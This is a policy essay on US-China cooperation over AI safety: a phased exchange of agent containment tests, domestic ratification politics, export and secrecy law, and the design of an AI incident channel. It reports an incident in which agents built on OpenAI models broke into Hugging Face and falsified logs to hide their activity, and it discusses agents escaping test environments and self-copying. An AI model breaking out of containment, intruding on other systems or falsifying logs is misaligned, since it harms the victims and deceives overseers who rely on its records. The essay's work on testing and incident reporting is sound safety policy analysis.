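Suppose the United States wants Chinese developers to adopt a containment test, which checks whether an AI agent tries to leave its test environment or copy itself elsewhere. The sequence below follows Osgood's steps, with moves that require greater sacrifices as the year goes on. CAISI is the American government's testing centre. Chinese officials could run the same sequence with the countries reversed.

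| Month | American move | Reply invited | If China refuses or stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAISI publishes an outline of its test, after a week's private notice to Beijing | A Chinese institute comments or publishes its own outline | Ask scientists in Singapore to review the outline, and go on to month 3 |
| 3 | An American developer publishes its results for a model already on sale, including the failures | A Chinese developer or institute does the same for one model | Test a Chinese open-weight model and send its developer the results a month before publishing them |
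| 6 | The developer lets a mixed team of scientists, some of them Chinese, run a limited number of containment tests on that model | A similar session on a Chinese model | Hold the session with scientists from third countries only, and keep a place open |
| 9 | The developer promises for six months to hold back any new model that fails the test until it has fixed the fault | One Chinese developer makes the same promise | Keep the promise until it expires, but ask no other American company to join |
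| 12 | Both sides review what each has done | A joint decision on the second year | Continue the tests at home and repeat the month 3 invitation |

The first reply would show who answers, but it would be almost no evidence of trust, because any institute can comment on an outline. Publishing failures is stronger evidence, since it embarrasses a company and gives its competitors something to quote. The promise in month 9 could lose a developer sales. A developer that planned to race ahead would be reluctant to make that promise and more reluctant to keep it, so Washington should base any increase in trust mainly on what happens after a model fails.

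The session in month 6 is the most likely to alarm people in Washington, given the copying accusations. A containment session might use 5,000 exchanges, far fewer than the millions in Anthropic's complaint. But even a few thousand well-chosen answers can help train a model, so the host should limit the tests to escape and self-copying and record every question. American companies bar Chinese firms from models such as Claude, while Americans freely test Chinese models whose weights are public. A supervised session would be a modest concession that reduces this imbalance and that Chinese scientists would value.

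Every American move needs someone's consent. The White House would have to let CAISI publish, and no agency can order a developer to hold back a model, so the plan depends on finding a willing company before the first announcement. None of the moves needs new money from Congress, so they avoid the funding problems that delayed oil deliveries to North Korea. If a move will be late, the United States should say so before the deadline and set a new date.

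The response to a breach should be limited. If a Chinese developer breaks the month 9 promise by releasing a model that failed, the American developer can suspend its own promise and explain what would restore it. The exchange of results should continue, because it is the best way to find out whether the next model is better.

New chip controls or new Chinese limits on minerals will probably arrive during the year. Washington should carry out whatever it has already announced, and tell Beijing at the start that it intends to. If China then suspends the exchange in protest, the American developer will still have a tested model, and the institute in Shanghai or the company in Beijing can still accept the invitation later.

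## Securing political and public consent at home

Even if an exchange of containment tests suited both governments, a senator, a ministry or a company could still stop it. Robert Strauss, who negotiated trade rules for President Carter, said he spent as much time bargaining with American industry, unions and members of Congress as with foreign governments. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) draws on experiences like his for its theory that a negotiator plays two games at once, one with foreign negotiators and one with the people at home who have to accept the result.

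### Two games at once

Putnam uses the term "win-set" for the set of all agreements that a negotiator could get accepted at home. Two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Putnam counts as acceptance any decision that an agreement needs to take effect, such as a two-thirds vote of the Senate or a ministry's willingness to carry out an order. The concept also applies outside democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special say over whether Japan would ratify a naval treaty.

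Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how soon one must tell the other about a serious AI accident. Washington wants speed and could get any deadline up to 72 hours accepted at home. Beijing wants time to investigate, and its ministries would accept any deadline of 24 hours or more. Both sides could therefore agree to anything from 24 to 72 hours. If the Ministry of State Security then insists on at least 60 hours to review each case, the range shrinks to between 60 and 72, and the Chinese negotiator can use the ministry's demand to get a result closer to what he wanted. If the ministry insists on 96 hours, the negotiation fails because Washington cannot get a deadline that long accepted at home.

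American negotiators have often used the Senate in this way. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but chooses not to. In involuntary defection, the negotiator intends to keep the promise but cannot. If a vice-premier promises accident reports and a security agency then classifies them, the Americans will see only that no reports arrive. They need to know which kind of defection occurred, because punishing the vice-premier would weaken the one official who tried to keep the bargain. But a government that never intended to comply can also blame its security agency.

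Domestic division can also help. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies, and Carter agreed to lift controls on American oil prices. According to Putnam, a minority within each government already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and it won because of that foreign pressure. American officials even invited their counterparts to press them harder on oil. A Chinese regulator who wants developers to run escape tests might similarly welcome an American proposal for such tests, provided that American officials don't publicly credit him.

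The people who lose most from an agreement usually fight hardest over it. An AI company knows what a delayed release would cost. But if an escaped AI agent is going to shut down a hospital in two years, the hospital's patients don't yet know they have a reason to lobby for the agreement. The less a group suffers when talks fail, the fewer agreements it will accept.

Historians have questioned how well the theory fits particular cases. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) challenges it using archives on the Vietnam talks. Those talks also show that a deal's domestic opponents can approach foreign governments directly. Richard Nixon's presidential campaign secretly encouraged South Vietnam to stay away from the negotiations until after the election.

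### Hawks, doves and the price of a treaty

Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, and people have said ever since that only a politician with his record of hostility to communism could have done it. Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested the idea on a representative sample of 1,200 American citizens in April and May 2017. Each person read about a fictional president in 2027, during high tension with China over the Arctic. The study randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether he withdrew troops and cancelled exercises or left things as they were.

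Conciliation raised disapproval of a dove by 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12, a 23-point advantage for the hawk. If the four groups were of about equal size, the margin of error on that advantage is roughly 11 points either way, so it is probably real but could be half as large as reported. Mattes and Weeks then told people how China had responded. When the gesture succeeded, the hawk gained approval overall, but the dove still lost some.

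Trump has an advantage in securing consent at home, because his voters are unlikely to suspect him of softness towards Beijing. His reputation for toughness may work against him abroad, though, because the Chinese have more reason to suspect a trick when a hawk makes a friendly gesture.

Voters do not ratify arms agreements, and Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, look instead at the bargaining between presidents and senators. They use a mathematical model and four historical cases. In the model, the value that a politician places on a situation is

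(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*),

where *m* is the share of resources his own country spends on arms, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* measures how hawkish he is. The first part is what remains for other uses, and the second is his country's share of whatever the two states are competing for.

To see what follows, suppose a country spends 15 per cent and its rival 10. A treaty would cut these to 12 and 5, but the rival might cheat and stay at 10. With *g* at 0.4 for a dove and 0.9 for a hawk, the formula gives these values:

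| | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Hawk | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.37 |

A dovish leader prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because he wanted to spend less anyway, so a worried senator learns nothing from his signature about whether the rival is trustworthy. A hawkish leader gains only if the rival complies, so his signature is evidence that he expects the rival to comply.

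A dovish president can build support for a treaty by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject and whose colleagues follow him. The senator will want something in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't restrict. His endorsement stays credible despite this concession because he would have demanded much more to support a dangerous treaty.

In 1972 Nixon's first agreements on strategic arms passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. One of his aides noted during the Moscow summit that the Republican right would be unhappy but had "nowhere else to go". Carter had a harder time with the next treaty in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a defence specialist, wanted the military budget to grow by 4 to 5 per cent a year instead of the 3 per cent Carter requested. Carter conceded about 4 per cent on 12 December. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter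 withdrew the treaty. Dan Caldwell, who studied the debate, believes that the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in August.

Barack Obama offered $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he sent the New START treaty to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans gained seats in that year's midterm elections, he raised the offer to $85 billion, and the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. George W. Bush had won unanimous approval for a similar treaty seven years earlier.

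Four cases can't prove the theory, especially since relations with Russia had worsened between Bush's treaty and Obama's. Senators in 2010 may have worried more about Russia than about Obama. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that international conditions also affect how much a president must concede to win ratification.

Their argument suggests how to compensate hawks for an AI agreement. Moscow does not seem to have objected to the extra American spending. Beijing objected loudly to the November chip rule, which may have reassured the same kind of senator. More money for defending American hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks would be a better concession, since China would have little reason to protest and hospitals already need the money.

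### Chinese reactions to threats and restraint

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, but they have reason to care whether citizens think them weak. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, one using a hypothetical crisis and the other reminding some participants of recent events. Participants disapproved more of inaction when their government had first explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning threats too vague to test. A government that stays vague can therefore sound tough and keep its freedom to compromise.

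In a study of 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty threats and broken commitments both drew substantial disapproval because people worried about China's reputation abroad. This gives a public Chinese promise some value. If Beijing told its citizens that it would report AI accidents to other countries, silence after an accident might embarrass it at home, although censors could keep the accident out of the news.

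*Can China Back Down* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) tested what would make restraint easier for the public to accept. The experiment, run in China in 2015, described a conflict with Japan. Leaders could reduce public pressure by threatening economic sanctions instead of force, invoking China's peaceful identity, citing the harm war would do to China's development, or accepting United Nations mediation. American military threats risked making the public more hostile. Negotiators of an AI agreement could use similar strategies. For example, Washington gives up little by mentioning the United Nations in an agreement that creates no duty to the organisation, and the mention may help a Chinese official present the agreement as China's own idea.

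Chinese officials often tell foreigners that popular nationalism leaves them no room to compromise. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* calls the effect of this claim apparently counterproductive. For *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, Chubb (2024) surveyed 799 international affairs experts in the region and beyond about a hypothetical crisis. When the crisis was kept private, American experts were the most confident that China would back down. News of Chinese public anger made them rate China's resolve higher, but publicity pushed experts towards standing firm more than towards compromise. In Putnam's terms, they became convinced that Beijing's win-set was small and shrank their own in response.

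Asking each side to imagine the other's fears does not reliably help. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* summarises parallel experiments in China and the United States in which taking the rival's perspective could backfire when people felt their country's identity or goals were threatened.

These experiments are good at isolating a cause because participants are randomly assigned to read different versions, but they are a weaker guide to how people would react to an AI agreement. Most people can easily picture an island or a military base and already have feelings about who should own it, while few have any feelings about an incident channel. In December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, the Pew Research Center found that 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty, which covered thousands of nuclear warheads. An agreement about testing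 AI agents might also go unnoticed until an accident or a political advertisement drew public attention to it.

The experiments also leave out the public debate that normally follows a policy, such as the company advertisements and Senate hearings missing from the Arctic scenario. Withdrawing troops obviously weakens a country's position, whereas many voters might see an agreement to test AI agents for escape as ordinary caution about their own country's companies. The results are therefore more useful for deciding how leaders should talk than for predicting whether an AI agreement would be popular.

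### Opinion on AI

Polls show much more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. A Stanford study found that 84 per cent of respondents in China were excited about AI, compared with 38 per cent in the United States, according to openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*. In a March 2026 NBC News poll of 1,000 registered American voters, only Iran and the Democratic Party had worse net ratings than AI of the subjects rated. In a Gallup poll of young Americans the same year, 18 per cent said they felt hopeful about AI.

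None of these questions was about cooperation with the rival. A person can be excited about AI and still want strict tests, or dislike it and still want America to stay ahead of China. Stanford's annual AI Index has usually taken such comparisons from the polling company Ipsos, whose Chinese panels are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. If this comparison also came from Ipsos, it is weak evidence of what the 451 million Chinese who live in the countryside think.

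In spring 2025, a Gallup survey asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help America compete with China. The result is more believable because the think tank had no obvious reason to want it. But the question did not mention China, and support for the rules would probably have been lower if it had asked about slower development "even if China takes the lead".

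Sponsorship is a bigger problem when a safety group or an industry lobby commissions a poll, because the sponsor can try several wordings and publish the one whose results it likes. A negotiator who wants to know what voters would accept should commission two versions of the poll, one with each side's best argument, and compare the results.

In China, fear can also distort survey answers. Researchers can estimate the distortion with a list experiment. They give half the sample a list of harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, without asking which. The other half gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive one, but no individual has revealed their view. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this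 method to measure support for the Communist Party. When asked directly, more than 90 per cent of people said they supported it, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent.

Criticising an AI model is much safer than criticising the Party, so the distortion is probably smaller. Some distortion is still likely, because the leadership has made AI a national priority and a cautious person may give a stranger the patriotic answer.

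Better evidence of what Chinese policymakers worry about comes from small groups. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly a dozen advisers to the Chinese government and companies to rank seven AI risks. They ranked jobs sixth in early 2024 but second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the rest, which included catastrophic risk. He calls the exercise "very unscientific", and in a group this small, one person changing their mind can alter a ranking. But the result fits the government's recent documents, and it is a reason not to assume that Chinese experts share Americans' priorities just because they attend the same conferences.

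### What the law allows

An exchange can be illegal even if the public supports it. The main American restrictions on sharing technical knowledge are the Export Administration Regulations, which can count a conversation as an export. If an engineer in San Francisco explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as an export to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or has certain other protected status.

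US export regulations do not cover published information, such as public papers and talks at open conferences. Americans can also share much unpublished knowledge about testing software with an ordinary Chinese company without a licence. But they need a licence to give an organisation on the Entity List almost anything the regulations cover, and officials usually start from a presumption of refusal. The list includes Zhipu and, since March 2025, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which helped organise the 2024 Beijing dialogue on AI red lines. An American team that wants to work with either should publish its method first and then discuss only what it has published.

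American officials also face limits. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their 1979 science agreement for five years, but narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. The Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011, restricts what NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy may spend on bilateral work with China. In its current form, it requires either a law specifically authorizing the work or advance certification to Congress, with the FBI's involvement, that the work will not leak technology.

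The White House office tested the clause almost at once by taking part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington in May 2011. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks, while Justice Department lawyers held that Congress could not constitutionally stop the president from choosing his own diplomats. Nobody settled the disagreement, which matters for AI because the same office helps set American AI policy and because Congress could extend the clause to another agency by adding a few words to a spending bill.

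China's restrictions are broader and harder to predict. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, requires people with access to secrets to get approval before they travel abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission. Companies must also pass a government security assessment before exporting data that officials class as important. The Counter-Espionage Law covers any document or data related to national security, which could include the log of an AI accident. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had also informally advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States.

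For the activities that an exchange on AI safety is most likely to involve, the position is roughly this:

| Activity | American permission | Chinese permission |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a published Chinese model | None | None |
| Presenting a published testing method | None, even to a listed lab | The employer's; an official's if the speaker holds secrets |
| Explaining an unpublished method in private | A licence for a listed lab, and for any lab if the technology is controlled | A check against secrecy and export rules |
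| Handing over an unpublished model | Depends on the model; Commerce has barred foreigners from some | Registration with the Ministry of Commerce, at least for listed technologies |
| Sending logs of an accident | A check for personal data and controlled technology | A security assessment if the data is "important", and a secrecy review |
| A meeting hosted by the White House science office | Certification to Congress | The foreign ministry's |

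The most valuable activities need the most permissions. Sharing logs is the hardest case because a company would have to seek consent during an emergency. If the decision is left to a lawyer in Beijing or San Francisco, a careful one will say no. The two governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts that a company may always send.

### Opponents and protectors

Some American companies profit from the belief that the country is in an AI race with China, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The day after Trump's second inauguration, the head of Scale AI, a data company with defence contracts, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement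 that America "must win the AI war". In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned that a Californian AI safety bill would let China take the lead.

Some of these people surely believe what they say, and China is a serious competitor. Transformer also has an interest, and discloses that its main funder has supported several of the think tanks behind the export controls it criticises. But one side has a lot of money. A political fund started by OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who share its views on AI. A member of Congress who backs joint tests with a Chinese lab can easily imagine being attacked for it in an advertisement.

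In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and Bessent responded that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set "the global standard". Within weeks, Bessent himself announced talks with Beijing and drew far less criticism than Sanders had. Mattes and Weeks would predict this difference, although Bessent also had the president's support.

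Nvidia opposes chip controls because it wants to sell chips, while Anthropic supports them and also calls for safety cooperation. A deal that does not cover chips would avoid setting the two companies against each other, and a containment test that every large developer already runs would threaten none of them.

Congress has less formal power over an incident channel than over a treaty, since Trump can agree to a channel without a Senate vote. It can still refuse to fund the channel's staff, summon the officials who operate it, or forbid an agency to take part. The Congress elected in November 2026 meets on 3 January 2027. Unpassed bills will lapse, and committees will get new members and in some cases new chairs, who choose which officials to question. Anyone who briefed the previous members will have to brief their successors. The 2010 midterms are a reason to hurry, because after them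 Obama had to concede more to get the Senate's approval for a treaty he had already signed.

Democrats have generally supported arms control more readily than Republicans. In 2003, Democrats who thought Bush's arms control treaty was too weak still preferred it to no treaty. Trump is more likely to have difficulty with his own supporters. Unlike the Republicans of 1972, they include investors who have a large fund and favor a different policy.

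**Security agencies** can quietly block a proposal by warning that it would expose secrets. They are also its most convincing defenders, for the same reason that Nunn was. The National Security Agency already decides which models the government should review, and senators know that it has no wish to help China. If its director told a closed hearing that a proposed test revealed nothing useful, he would persuade more senators than computer scientists could.

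In Beijing, the obstacles are rival ministries and the leadership's fear of unrest. After ChatGPT appeared, the leaders asked the state planning commission to coordinate AI policy because they did not want to leave it to the internet regulator, whose main concern was control. Sheehan has heard that the regulator has since become more accommodating to companies, while the planners worry about jobs. Sheehan also reports, as a rumour, that He Lifeng, the vice-premier who now meets Bessent, became personally worried about jobs and commissioned a study. If this is true, Bessent's counterpart takes at least one AI danger seriously, though not the one the Americans want to discuss.

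The fear of unrest goes back partly to Wuhan in 2024, where a taxi company accused robotaxi makers of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The complaint spread across Chinese social media, and several policy advisers told Sheehan that the affair had changed official thinking. State media now tell companies and platforms not to feed public anxiety about AI. A Chinese official may therefore agree to warn Washington privately about an escaped agent but refuse any deal under which either government would publish the warning. American negotiators may want public reports, perhaps to satisfy Congress, but these will probably be among the hardest points to win.

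A slowdown would meet a different obstacle in China, where schoolchildren learn that "backwardness invites beatings," a lesson drawn from the country's defeats by foreign powers in the nineteenth century. According to openDemocracy, both the state and ordinary people feel that they must not fall behind again. Xi could probably impose a pause on developers, but he would have to explain why it was not another humiliation.

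What politicians say in one capital also affects supporters of safety in the other. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington published its plan for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails.

### Secret talks, early briefings and public argument

Most diplomats prefer to negotiate in secret. Putnam explains that publicity tends to bring in people who lose little if talks fail, and their demands narrow the range of deals that could win approval at home. Secrecy let American and Iranian officials explore terms in Oman that neither side could have mentioned in public. But a secret deal has few defenders when it becomes public. In the 1980s the American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted to trade arms for hostages, and their talks collapsed as soon as the public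 learned of them. A written deal is also hard to keep secret in Washington, because the law requires the State Department to send Congress the text of international agreements and, since 2023, of many non-binding ones.

Briefing a few influential people early can win a deal some defenders, but it also gives them time to demand more concessions, and they may withdraw their support anyway. Carter's administration let an associate of Senator Henry Jackson, the leading hawk, join the delegation that negotiated the 1979 SALT II treaty. The associate resigned just before the signing, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Obama's officials had at least thirty exchanges about the New START treaty with the Republican senator Jon Kyl, but he was not persuaded and withdrew his support in November 2010. They rescued the treaty by winning over another Republican, Bob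 Corker, and keeping the funding they had pledged for the nuclear weapons complex. It is therefore unwise to rely on a single endorser, or to tell him that he is the only one.

Public argument can win new supporters. Woodrow Wilson hoped it would when he toured the country in 1919 to save the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected the treaty. A leader who argues for a deal in public also finds it harder to accept a weaker one. If Trump promised voters full access to Chinese accident reports, he could hardly sign an agreement for a two-page summary, even if the summary contained everything an American hospital needed.

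Whether to prepare a measure privately or announce it beforehand depends on how it would look if a hostile newspaper revealed it. An agreed form for reporting accidents would look harmless, so officials can draft it privately, show it to members of both parties on the relevant committees, and publish it when it is done. A session in which Chinese scientists question an American model would look terrible, so its organisers should announce it beforehand and name a known hawk who has checked the arrangements. The exchange with China's nuclear laboratories had no such person to defend it when the Cox Committee began asking about espionage.

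Beijing would probably prefer not to announce a session beforehand. Chinese officials gain little from announcing a session that might fail, and they may need the leadership's approval before they can say anything. The Americans could offer to announce only their own part in it.

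## Setting up an incident channel that is answered in a crisis

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on a line the two militaries had set up for emergencies. Wei refused the call, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, describe a series of such failures and conclude that Beijing rarely uses its crisis lines in a crisis.

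A telephone line for AI incidents could easily go unanswered too, and it might be of little use even if somebody answered. A diplomat who hears that an AI agent has left its test environment can't judge whether to wake a minister, so each side has to name contacts who are on duty day and night, some of whom understand the technology. The contacts need authority to share facts before their leaders have settled on a position. They also need a threshold for sending a notice and a shared form that is quick to fill in. Regular tests show whether the contacts still hold those jobs. The two governments have to agree in a calm period that the channel will stay open during a political crisis.

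### Lines to Moscow and lines to Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, writes that the Soviet ambassador in Washington had relied on a telegraph messenger and could only hope the messenger didn't dawdle. Operators tested the hotline every hour, and it carried text instead of speech, which gave each side time to read a message carefully before replying.

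During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate and had no part in the war. An AI notice would serve much the same purpose by explaining an alarming event before the other side draws its own conclusions.

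The United States and China agreed on a presidential line in 1998, a defence line in 2008 and a line for cybercrime in 2016, but the record is poor. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's call for several days. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, who have proposed a channel for AI incidents, write that calls on the presidential line went unanswered both times. Freeman and McFarland write that in 2001 the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Both accounts may be true, since they seem to concern different calls.

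The defence line is also slow when it works, because a call needs 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. It did help in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officers feared that President Trump would start a war before the election and General Mark Milley, the senior American officer, used it to reassure his counterpart. The Pentagon had already learned of the Chinese fear through unofficial dialogues. Ruhl cautions that most crisis communications are classified, so the public record may leave out other successful calls.

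### Why Beijing doesn't answer

China objects to American ships and aircraft patrolling near its coast. Its leaders suspect that a hotline for managing accidents makes these patrols safer for the Americans and therefore more frequent. On that view, answering a call during a crisis helps legitimise the patrols that caused it.

The argument has some force for patrols at sea, which are deliberate, but less for an AI agent that escapes by accident. A Chinese official might still suspect that American laboratories will take less care if they can make up for each accident with a polite notice, and an American official might suspect the same of Chinese laboratories. The two governments can limit this problem by requiring each notice to list what the laboratory has shut down, and by keeping the right to demand compensation through other channels.

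Freeman and McFarland offer two more explanations that matter for an AI channel. Chinese officials below the top leadership cannot safely speak to a foreign government until their superiors have agreed on a response, which may take days. Chinese strategists have also described crises as chances to gain leverage, and a government that wants leverage may prefer to keep the other side uncertain.

Ruhl has also proposed a text line on which an official can acknowledge a message without replying to it, which would partly remedy the delay. A duty officer in Beijing could then confirm receipt in minutes without saying anything his superiors might later disown. But no design can make a government answer if it has decided that silence benefits it.

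### Two naval agreements

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other so closely that some collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 barred captains from aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, and required them to use agreed signals when they manoeuvred nearby. The two navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés and reviewed the year's incidents at an annual meeting run by naval officers. These reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and, in 1983, shot down a Korean airliner. The agreement could not prevent a deliberate collision, as when Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

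The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up meetings but no rules for ships. After the Hainan collision, the two sides used the meetings to argue about whether American surveillance flights were lawful. They added rules of behaviour only in 2014, and those were non-binding. The Soviet navy sailed the world's oceans and wanted safe passage for its own ships, whereas China mostly wanted the Americans to leave.

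An AI channel should copy the US-Soviet naval agreement's precise rules and regular review by specialists. American and Chinese laboratories are more like the two Cold War navies than American and Chinese forces off China's coast, because each side runs agents that could stray into the other's networks.

The newer arrangement is at least in use. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the two militaries held their annual maritime meeting in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit, reviewed how they had followed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. These talks follow a September promise, reported by CBS News, to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications. Global Times mentions no discussion of AI at either meeting. The Shanghai meeting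 went ahead just after Washington tightened its chip rules. This suggests that routine military contact can survive a trade dispute while the two presidents are on good terms, though a crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test.

### Hearing from one's own laboratories first

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. Both companies are American, but if Hugging Face had been Chinese, Beijing would have had four days to decide who was behind the attack before OpenAI had anything to report.

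The agent incidents of 2026 made notification a practical matter. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. The incidents also show that the victim may know first, so a channel has to let governments ask about an incident as well as admit to causing one.

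A government can't pass on information that its own laboratories haven't reported. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. If officials needed another 48 hours to arrange a call on the defence line, Beijing would hear after five days. An agent that reached a new hospital every six hours would have reached 20 by then. California already requires reports within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but neither law creates a direct route to the officials who talk to China.

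The US federal government has only begun to prepare for AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026), which presents the American testing agencies' plans for federal incident response, is subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space".

China has more reporting rules, but they are poorly suited to this danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) notes that AI services must promptly inform the authorities when they find illegal content or misuse. Those rules cover services offered to the public, so an agent that escapes during a private test may fall outside them, though China's rules on cybersecurity incidents might apply instead. Regulators who want a stricter rule can cite Xi, who called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI at a 2026 forum, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance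 from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies extreme AI risks.

Both governments could fix this with a short rule requiring any developer that loses control of an agent with access to outside networks to tell a named duty desk within an hour, even if it does not yet know what the agent has done. Elmgren and Koh favor starting work on the channel before domestic reporting is mature, because both will take time to develop. That seems right, as long as neither government treats early silence as proof that nothing has happened.

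### Designs for the channel

Elmgren and Koh's proposal, a preview of research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the most developed design for incident notices. The channel would be bilateral, because two parties can agree faster than a larger group. Its use would be voluntary, and it would carry only technical facts about incidents. Civilian agencies would run it, since governments tend to cut military contacts first when relations worsen. Officials would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep the channel working. Both governments would formally recognise it and renew it at intervals, and they could widen it later.

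The proposal covers malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors, but not attacks that are clearly the work of a state. It defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and which "requires an urgent large-scale response". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would want to discuss, for example, an AI-driven shutdown of a hospital, but a shutdown at a single hospital might not meet that definition.

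Elmgren and Koh mention a three-tier framework for when and how to use the channel, but their preview does not define the tiers. One possible division builds on the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), on which they draw. The forum, an association of large AI developers, distinguishes between continuously sharing safety knowledge, formally reporting a particular incident, and responding to it. The lowest tier could be a monthly exchange of lessons and test messages. The middle tier could be a notice within a day of a serious incident that the laboratory has contained. The top tier could be an immediate notice, with technical staff on both sides working together, when an agent has not yet been contained. IAPS has since published a memo on putting the channel into operation, which recommends a standard text template.

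Other designs make different choices:

| Design | What it carries | Who would run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmgren and Koh | Voluntary notices of urgent incidents | The State Department with CAISI; the Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration | The high threshold may leave out a single hospital |
| Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* | Definitions, routine exchanges, notices and reviews afterwards | A coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups | More meetings for an angry government to cancel |
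| Ruhl | Civilian and military incidents | A new line or the existing hotlines | The existing lines have often gone unanswered |
| *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* | Reports within 48 hours above fixed thresholds | The countries' AI safety institutes | Too slow while an agent is still moving |

Godek and Elmgren's design, also for IAPS, borrows the regular meetings of the 1998 maritime agreement. The design's post-incident reviews would be a useful addition to Elmgren and Koh's channel, because officials who have worked through a small accident together will handle a large one better. Ruhl proposes an agreement modeled on the 1971 American-Soviet accord, in which each side promised to report nuclear accidents and warn of some missile launches. He also proposes that the two countries announce major AI training runs. Those announcements would reveal a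 great deal to a competitor, and the channel is more likely to win approval without them.

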